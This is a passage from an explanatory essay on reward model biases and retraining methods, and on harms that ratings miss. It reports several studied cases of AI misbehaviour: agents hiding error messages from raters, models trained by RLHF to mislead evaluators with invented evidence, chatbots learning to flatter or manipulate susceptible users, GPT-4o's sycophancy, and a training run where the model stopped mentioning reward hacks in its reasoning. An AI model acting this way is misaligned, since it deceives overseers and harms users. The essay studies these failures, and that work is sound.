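- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated answer higher. The same share for the human majority is the human skew.
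- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose different answers.

A reward model can match the human skew and still disagree with people on every pair. If people favour the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the model favours it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100%. Miscalibration is always at least as large as the gap between the two skews, so a large gap means a lot of disagreement.

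The four reward models in the study were all trained on the Skywork preference data. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of these pairs. By this standard, their strong preference for lists was not an error. The reward models favoured the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who favoured it in roughly 50% of pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges favoured it in about 75–85%.

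Some of the measured disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The judges reached 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Even a model that had perfectly learned people's average taste would often disagree with such votes on individual pairs.

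To look for a cause, the team examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two responses was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But when the rewrites changed only the jargon, people chose the version with jargon in just 20.9% of pairs. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies other things that people value, such as expertise, and little in that data would teach a reward model to separate them.

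### What retraining changed

To build the retraining data, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given attribute. They used GPT-4o to add the attribute to the rejected response, then labelled the original chosen response as better than this new version. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute, and added 250 ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon.

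These pairs do not isolate the attribute, because the chosen response was already better before GPT-4o altered its rival. They also contain no ties, so the attribute is always on the losing side. We would expect them to teach dislike rather than indifference, and the results are consistent with that:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
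|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Vagueness and jargon account for all of the improvement in miscalibration. Miscalibration on the other three attributes together rose slightly, though none of those changes is distinguishable from zero. The largest improvement was on vagueness, for which the researchers had supplied the human judgements themselves.

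Before retraining, the models matched people's preference for structure, but afterwards they chose lists less often than people did. The team calls this overcorrection, and uses the same word for sycophancy, where retraining moved the models further below the human rate. But a developer who thinks chatbots should flatter people less than people would like could call the sycophancy result a success. Measuring miscalibration means treating the majority's taste as the correct answer, and choosing that standard is a decision about what the reward model is for.

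Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Training on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one round worked about as well as treating each separately, and lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 0.9%. The team compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pairs, so some of the effect could come from the extra training itself.

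### Crome's list of what counts

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name each unwanted attribute before they could train against it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid this by naming the wanted attributes instead. Their method, called Crome, divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only accompany quality in the data. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that this dependence would stay the same with different annotators or answer-writers, while the spurious correlations might change.

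The method then has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that matter, with weights that add up to 1. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).
2. Gemini makes the chosen answer worse in one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer better in one attribute at a time. To reduce accuracy, for example, it changed a statement that greenhouse gases trap heat into one that they make the sky brighter. Each original and its rewrite form a pair with the better version marked, which teaches sensitivity.
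3. The method takes two answers to one question, places both under an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play appear under a question about the difference between two kinds of computer cable connection. Neither answers the question, so whatever distinguishes them should not matter. This teaches invariance.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores all the new pairs, and the method keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about. The new model then trains on the original and new pairs together, about 3.5 times as much data as before.

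The paper uses a proof to explain why naming the causal attributes might be enough. If a rewrite changes one causal attribute and no spurious ones, the spurious attributes' own weights drop out of the comparison, just as the weight on harm did in the two-weight example. Choosing the smallest set of weights that fits the data then sets them to zero. The proof assumes perfect rewrites, yes-or-no attributes and a simple formula for the reward. In practice, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the method needs the ties.

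The team compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also mixes answers from different questions. These are the accuracies of reward models built from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that score each answer separately:

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
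| RewardBench, chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and scores in both chat categories got worse. A version that reads two answers together gained more over RRM, with 5.3 points on RewardBench overall and 12.4 on safety. Crome also improved on reWordBench, although its training pairs did not include the specific changes in that benchmark, such as stray punctuation and irrelevant text. Adding ties of any kind worked better than using only the pairs that teach sensitivity. Crome also beat RRM when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, replaced Gemini, so the gains don't depend entirely on Gemini's abilities.

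### What the unrelated question leaves out

Suppose the score splits, as Mao and colleagues proposed, into a part g(y) that depends on the response alone and a part h(x, y) that also depends on the prompt. If h is about equal for two irrelevant answers, a tie between answers A and B under an unrelated question requires

g(A) = g(B)

This removes any bonus that bullet points earn regardless of the question, but h can still reward bullet points in answers that are on topic. Srivastava and colleagues likewise describe the lesson as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant. Crome's ties therefore train a narrower invariance than the word "spurious" suggests.

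They may also train an invariance that nobody wants. If the waste-site and ditch answers to the paint thinner question were both put under a question about computer cables, Crome would label them a tie. But advice to pour solvent into a ditch endangers the neighbour's well whatever the man asked, so there is a good case that harm belongs in g. The tie trains harm out of g, and the reward model then has to relearn it through h, from pairs with relevant questions. Crome's higher safety accuracy suggests that it did so for the kinds of harm RewardBench covers. It would have no pairs from which to relearn harms that appear only outside the relevant pairs.

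### Using counterfactuals as probes

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the edited answers to decide how much to trust each original comparison. It applies fixed rules to the chosen response in each pair, which strip out headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive passages, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, an edit must keep every number and most of the original words.

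Let m be the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and m′ the gap after an edit to the chosen one. The sensitivity of an example is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking

where μ sets the size of the penalty for reversals. The example's weight in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is then

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the chosen response leads by 0.6, but by only 0.2 without its bullet points, s is 0.4 and the example gets 0.6 of its normal weight. The weight reaches its minimum, a tenth of normal, when s reaches 0.9. The method recalculates the weights throughout training because an example that looks harmless early on may later become one that the model gets right for the wrong reason.

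On RM-Bench questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. It stayed almost the same where the right answer was more elaborate. Calculating the weights once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from 69.0% without weighting to 66.4%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

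The team also tried training on the edited pairs, with the edited response still marked as better than the rejected one. The smaller model's average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the team gave these pairs more weight. This is mild evidence against adding counterfactual pairs as new data, at least when simple rules produce them. The differences are small, and the rules sometimes remove something useful.

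Reducing an example's weight also discards information about what annotators wanted. If someone chose an answer because its steps were in a numbered list, removing the list should shrink the gap, and DynaCF will then treat the choice as unreliable. s is measured in points of reward, so weights may also fall simply because the model's scores spread out during training.

### Where the value choices enter

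Each method requires someone to decide which differences matter, and the decision enters at several points.

A language model decides, question by question, which attributes count as quality. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting and length as examples of spurious attributes, yet Gemini gave format and conciseness a quarter of the total weight for the question about global warming. That is reasonable, since the user had asked for a table. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the model's role in the version of the paper published in 2026, where they refer to attributes that are causally relevant, or that "the oracle deems to be", the oracle being the language model. The assumption that these attributes would determine the reward in the same way for any annotator is also doubtful, since annotators preferred refusals in HH-RLHF and rejected them in LMArena.

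Labeling two responses a tie also requires someone to decide which features are spurious. Moya and colleagues define a tie as two responses with the same core features and different spurious ones, and assume that preferences depend only on the core features. They show mathematically how to reduce a model's reliance on the spurious features. If someone classifies an attribute that matters as spurious, the same method would reduce the model's reliance on that attribute too.

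The instructions given to the rewriter determine what stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. That makes it more useful to someone who wants to know how much exercise to do, and training against it would teach the reward model to undervalue that detail.

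Rewriting errors of this kind have a disproportionate effect because the methods favor pairs whose scores differ most. Moya and colleagues recommend choosing the ties with the widest score gaps, and found that this worked as well as a larger random selection. Crome keeps a tie only if the first reward model gives one of the two answers more than a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of at least 0.85. A wide gap can mean that the model is responding to a superficial difference, but it can also mean that the rewriter changed the substance and the model detected the change. In the second case, the tie label is wrong, and the method still selects the pair for training.

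### One hedge, opposite labels

Suppose the man with the paint thinner asks whether the waste site on Mill Road accepts solvents. One answer is "Yes, it does," and the other is "I'm not certain, but I think it does." Two developers want to use this pair to retrain a reward model.

The first developer's list is accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness. The plain answer is better by this list, because both answers make the same claim about the site and the hedge only adds words. The second developer's list replaces conciseness with honesty about uncertainty. The plain answer is still better if the site accepts solvents, but otherwise the hedged answer is better because it gives the man a reason to phone before he drives there. A third developer might follow rules like those in DynaCF, which treat a confident tone as a surface feature, and label the pair a tie.

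| What the developer thinks hedging is | Label if the claim is true | Label if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Plain is better | Plain is better |
| Honesty about uncertainty | Plain is better | Hedged is better |
| Tone | Tie | Tie |

When the claim is false, the first two developers give the same pair opposite labels, and neither has made a technical mistake. Fein and colleagues take the second view. They say an unbiased reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer.

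Crome's example about global warming contains both views of closing caveats. The chosen answer ends with a caveat that the issue is complex and has other causes. Gemini's notes list acknowledging complexity as improving clarity, and unnecessary concluding phrases as reducing conciseness. Gemini added a similar caveat when it made the rejected answer more complete, and the pair taught the reward model to prefer the caveat. A rewrite for conciseness could have deleted the same sentence and taught the reward model to prefer answers without it.

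Existing reward models behave more like the first developer's. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. In an older test, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for those expressing certainty, and −1.86 for those expressing doubt. Annotators in the preference data were also biased against doubt, though they showed no bias towards certainty. The second developer would therefore be overruling the annotators, much as a developer who trains against flattery does.

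The second developer's labels may also fail to produce the intended reward model. Suppose the claims in the training pairs are true 80% of the time, and the reward model cannot tell which ones. It then sees the plain answer win in 80% of pairs, and the weight it learns for hedging is

−ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ −1.4

This penalizes every hedge, including those on false claims, which is close to what the first developer wanted. If half the claims were true, the weight would be zero, and the model would ignore hedging even though nobody had labelled any pair a tie. To learn the second developer's rule, the reward model needs a way to judge whether a claim is likely to be true, which no choice of labels can provide.

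Hedging can also change when training doesn't target it. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during GRPO training, and the policy's answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without overcorrecting or shifting the optimisation pressure elsewhere. Scores on a fixed set of answers can't show this either, because a policy trained on the corrected reward will write different answers.

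## Harms that no rating recorded

A rating can only reflect what the rater knew when giving it. For example, one of two disposal tips might recommend pouring solvent into a ditch that drains towards a neighbour's well. The annotator comparing the tips doesn't know where the ditch leads, the solvent may take months to reach the well, and the neighbour who drinks from it never rates the tips. Such harms can vary greatly between answers and still be missing from the ratings. They therefore differ from attributes that never vary in the data and from errors that raters can see but the scores miss.

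### Omitted attributes and shared resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a designer gives an AI agent an objective that covers only some of what the designer cares about. One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and measures total value as their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100.

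Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The system starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and shifts resources towards what it is told to increase:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
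| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who checked the results early would conclude that the objective worked well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the agent could trade a little of it for more of an attribute that the reward includes. In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and, roughly speaking, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

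The proofs assume that every attribute uses up part of a shared resource. In the paint thinner case, the resource is the man's time. He has to drive to the waste site to protect the well, so a reward based on his time but not on the well is higher if he uses the ditch. If the waste site were next door, leaving the well out of the reward would do less damage. The proofs also assume that the agent optimises its objective completely, which RLHF does not do.

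One remedy in the paper is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the reference model looks similar, but it limits how much the probabilities of answers change, regardless of how those answers affect people. Another remedy is for the designer to keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

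### Raters who see only part of what happened

The designer in that model leaves attributes out of the objective, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who care about everything that matters but see only part of it. In the main example, an AI agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case an error appears in the log if the installation fails. It can also add a command that discards error messages, or skip CUDA altogether. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure, and assigns probability p to a hidden failure.

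To put numbers on this, suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping CUDA 0. Installations succeed half the time. A log that doesn't mention CUDA then seems to be worth −6p. If p is 0.2, the three policies compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
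| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs it normally | 3 | 3 |
| Installs it and discards errors | 2 | 4.4 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to discard errors, although the rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones. The rater scores a silent log higher than an error message whenever p is below two thirds, so only a very suspicious rater would remove the incentive. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their version of the example, and in their experiments the trained agent's behaviour switched exactly at that threshold.

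Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that a missing entry means the agent skipped the installation, training favours the long log.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that whenever training on partial views leads to a policy that is not truly the best, that policy shows at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on an identity. For any policy,

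apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so the gap between apparent and true value must be larger for the trained policy. Either raters overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification because the policy has given up true value to make a better impression. "Deceptive" here means only that the policy gets more reward by causing false beliefs, not that it intends to.

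The result follows from this identity, so it shows what kind of failure to expect but not how large it will be. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula given what they believe. Lang and colleagues consider the second assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

A developer who knew exactly what raters inferred from each log could only partly correct for it. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded errors, so no number of comparisons can show how raters would value the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where ordinary training had failed. It led to the best policy in three, and they attributed one of those successes to luck.

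A reward model can still learn to penalize a harm that annotators only partly see. If annotators suspect that one ditch in ten drains towards a well, they may mark down every answer that recommends a ditch slightly, and the reward model can learn that average penalty. The penalty will be too small when the ditch does drain towards a well and too large when it doesn't.

### Answers that mislead evaluators

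Even when raters can see everything relevant, they may not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this through ordinary feedback training, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

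The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments by people with no time limit, and the other from comparisons of general chatbot responses by visitors to a public website. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

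People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for a question and 10 for a program. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Task and reward | Answers people approved | Errors in people's judgements | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Questions, reward from general chat | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
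| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before training. The last column counts only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. After training, the question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made arguments with subtle fallacies. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

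The time limits matter a great deal here. Before training, people judging the question-answering model were already wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Training with one of the reward models raised their error rate to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators with an hour per question might not have been misled. But one of the reward models had learned from judgements made without a time limit, so careful ratings did not prevent the problem.

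Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that inspects a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the models in their study. Those models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

### Users who reward harm to themselves

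Chatbot companies also collect ratings from their users, who may like an answer that harms them later. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied this in simulation. In one setting, a therapy chatbot talks to a patient played by a second language model, which rates each reply from 1 to 10. Some simulated patients want the chatbot to endorse their decision to overspend, while others want it to tell them not to. Policies trained on such ratings learned to manipulate the susceptible users.

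It may seem that a small number of susceptible users could do little damage, since the rest would outvote them. A calculation shows why this fails. Suppose 5% of users give 9 for an endorsement and 2 for a warning, and the other 95% do the opposite:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Endorses overspending for everyone | 2.35 |
| Warns everyone | 8.65 |
| Endorses it only for susceptible users | 9.00 |

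A policy that couldn't tell the users apart would warn everyone. But the chatbot in the simulation receives notes from earlier sessions, which may reveal what a patient wants to hear. GRPO compares replies within one conversation, so in a susceptible user's conversation the endorsement scores 7 points higher than the warning, no matter how rare such users are. The developer sees the average rating rise from 8.65 to 9 and most users still getting good advice.

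The simulated patients had instructions to reward endorsement. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns to follow such an incentive when training contains one, but it does not show how many real users reward endorsement.

One proposed remedy is to delay the rating until the consequences are visible. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the consequences instead of waiting for real ones, and the rater reads the simulation before judging the advice. When a chatbot endorses overspending, a rater who judges the advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that prediction. If the rater first reads that the rent went unpaid, they no longer have to predict the outcome, so persuasive wording has less influence on the rating.

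The simulated outcome can include only information the simulator has or can infer. If no one in the conversation mentions where the ditch drains, the simulated month may end with the garage clean and the man satisfied. Because the contaminated well belongs to someone else, even a perfect simulation would not help if the raters consider only how things went for the user.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

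OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

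A simple sum shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a sycophantic reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on user feedback, and user feedback has a share w of the total weight. The sycophantic reply's lead in the combined reward is

0.6w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.3

If w is one third, the lead is zero, and the combined reward is invariant to sycophancy even though neither signal is. With β at 0.05, as in earlier examples, optimal training multiplies the odds of the sycophantic reply by about 0.09 when w is 0.2 and by about 20 when w is 0.5. A moderate change in w can therefore turn a strong deterrent into a strong incentive without anyone deciding that sycophancy is acceptable.

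In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related error, in which a reward function gives some credit to a step that is valuable only because it leads to a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long stretch with little reward, so an agent that stays at the intermediate step earns more on average and never moves on. Reassurance could work in the same way. It can help someone face a problem, but if each reassuring reply earns a thumbs-up, a chatbot may earn more by reassuring the person indefinitely.

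Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But OpenAI's evidence against the thumbs-up signal in particular is limited. The company called its explanation an early assessment, said several changes may have contributed, and did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

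### A penalty on written reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer give developers another view of what happened, and training can distort that view too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are reward hacks, solutions that earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

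| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen hacking appear to fall by more than half while it was rising. The 61% refers to vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. If the 26% increase applied to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

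Nobody rewarded concealment in this run, but with an algorithm such as GRPO, penalising the hacks that the model mentions lowers the group average. This raises the relative score of every other response, including hacks that the model doesn't mention. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

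### Telling ignored harms from rewarded ones

As the two-weight example showed, a reward can ignore a harm and still make it more common. The scores of the policy's own answers can reveal this. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the paint thinner question, and the reward model gives 1 to short answers and 0 to long ones:

| Advice | Answers | Short answers | Average score | Average score minus group average |
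|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| Waste site | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

A short ditch answer and a short waste-site answer both score 1, so a paired test would correctly find that the reward model ignores the well. But training would still make the ditch answer more common, because it takes fewer words to explain.

The last column, a response's score relative to its group, is called its advantage. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an openly released language model, a behaviour grows in reinforcement learning in line with how common it already is times its average advantage. In a simplified form of training, this is easy to derive. If each response's probability grows by a small constant η times that probability times the response's advantage, then adding up all the responses that show the behaviour gives

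growth = η × share of responses with the behaviour × their average advantage

Combining this with a paired test separates three cases:

| Score gap when only the harm changes | Average advantage of the policy's harmful answers | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Ignores the harm and leaves it alone |
| None | Positive | Rewards the harm indirectly, through something that accompanies it |
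| In favour of the harmful answer | Positive | Rewards the harm directly |

If a reward model directly favours harmful answers, correcting that preference may be enough to fix the problem. If it favours brevity, and the harmful answers happen to be brief, a developer has to penalise the harm or stop rewarding brevity.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward depended only on whether a program passed two tests, so it could not have favoured unreadable code directly. The code still became harder to read, either because unreadable programs passed more often or because the policy drifted for reasons unrelated to the reward. In the question-answering experiment, the reward models took the arguments as input, so they could have rewarded invented evidence directly. Scoring the same argument with and without the invented evidence would help show whether they did.

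A rise in harm during training is therefore not enough to show that the reward caused it. Repeating the run without the suspected cause is better evidence, as in Google's comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general approach, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups.

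All of these tests require someone to identify the harmful answers using information the raters lacked. That information is the full error output for the hidden installation failure, the patient's finances some months later for the overspending, and a map of the wells for the ditch.

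## Which invariances were intended

Tests can show that a reward model ignores something, but not that anyone wanted it to. To establish intent, we need statements people made about the model, such as published guidelines, labelling instructions or the stated aim of an experiment. We also need to decide what to conclude when there are no such statements, because a person can be responsible for ignoring something they never thought about.

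### Ignoring as a judgement

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen analysed moral principles by the information they leave out. He argued in *Information and invariance in normative choice* (1986) that every principle of choice uses some kinds of information and excludes others, usually implicitly. He had already applied this analysis in *On Weights and Measures* (1977) to the conditions that economists place on judgements of social welfare. Such a condition makes certain information "inadmissible", so the judgement is invariant to it.

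For example, a voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same whenever voters swap votes. Suppose three people vote on a proposal, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and their votes are 1, 1 and −1. Under majority rule the proposal passes, and it still passes if the first and third voters swap. Now suppose the first voter is rich and has three times the usual weight. The total is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 before the swap and −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 after it, so the result depends on who cast which vote.

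The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively when people change their votes. Anyone who adopts majority rule therefore ignores who cast each vote, whether or not they intended to.

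Sen (2011) points out in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that majority rule also takes no account of how strongly people feel. If two people would slightly prefer to use the ditch and the neighbour with the well strongly objects, the ditch wins by two votes to one. This happens because the ballot has no place to record strength of feeling, not because of anonymity. People who argued for years about equal votes may never have considered what the ballot leaves out. Preference datasets lose the same information when developers keep only the winner of each comparison.

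One could object that Sen was writing about principles that people propose and defend, whereas a reward model may ignore something only because of the pairs that annotators happened to see. A smoke alarm cannot detect carbon monoxide, but that doesn't mean its manufacturer thinks carbon monoxide is harmless. Voting theory supports part of this objection. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a voting rule is just a mapping from votes to results, and different instructions can produce the same mapping. Two reward models could likewise give the ditch answer and the waste-site answer equal scores for different reasons. The developer of one might have decided that outsiders should not count, while the other might have been trained on pairs that never differed in harm to outsiders.

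So we can't infer an intention from a score. But someone who knows what a reward model ignores and uses it anyway is responsible for the consequences, even if the gap was accidental. A developer who learns from a paired test that a reward model ignores harm to neighbours can retrain it, add a separate safety check, or stop using it for questions where such harm arises. If they do none of these, they have accepted the consequences for the neighbours.

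Every reward model ignores countless differences between responses, and no developer could list them all. Whether a developer is to blame for not knowing about one therefore depends on whether a reasonable search would have found it. If another stage of training supplies what the reward model leaves out, the developer is responsible for how the whole system behaves.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

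When developers want a model to ignore an attribute, they often call the attribute spurious. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) uses this example to show that a spurious correlation can still be useful, since someone could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

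They then looked at how machine-learning researchers use the word. They read 65 papers closely to work out what reasons researchers give for rejecting a correlation, and checked the resulting categories against 222 more. Only 12 of the 287 papers, or 4%, relied on causation. Far more common were four other standards, and a paper could use several. The last column applies each standard to a finding described earlier, that reward models scored rule-based translations into African American Language lower than the same answers in standard English:

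| A model should use a correlation only if | Share of papers | Is the preference for standard English spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| It holds in new data | 44% | No, if new annotators share it |
| It is relevant to the task | 36% | Yes, if the task is to give correct advice |
| It is not harmful | 28% | Yes, if it disadvantages people who write in other dialects |
| A person would use it for the same task | 18% | No, if annotators use it |

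A developer could therefore call the preference either spurious or legitimate without making a factual mistake. Bell and Wang describe a similar conflict in content moderation. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so comments that mention them are more likely to be abusive. This correlation holds in new data, but a filter that relies on it will remove innocent comments about those groups.

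Each standard also requires the researcher to make a choice. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so a researcher who wants one that holds in new data has to choose which new data matter. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify this. People in different cultures perceive some images differently, so "what a person would use" depends on the person. In many fields, such as medical diagnosis, developers want models to do better than people, and copying human reasoning may hinder that.

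Even with a causal definition, someone would still have to choose which outcome a reward model's attributes are supposed to cause. If annotators pick longer answers because of their length, length causes their choices, and by the statistical definition its correlation with those choices is not spurious. If the outcome is how much the answer helps the user, length may well be spurious. Crome, one of the retraining methods, defines quality causally, but a language model supplies its list of causes.

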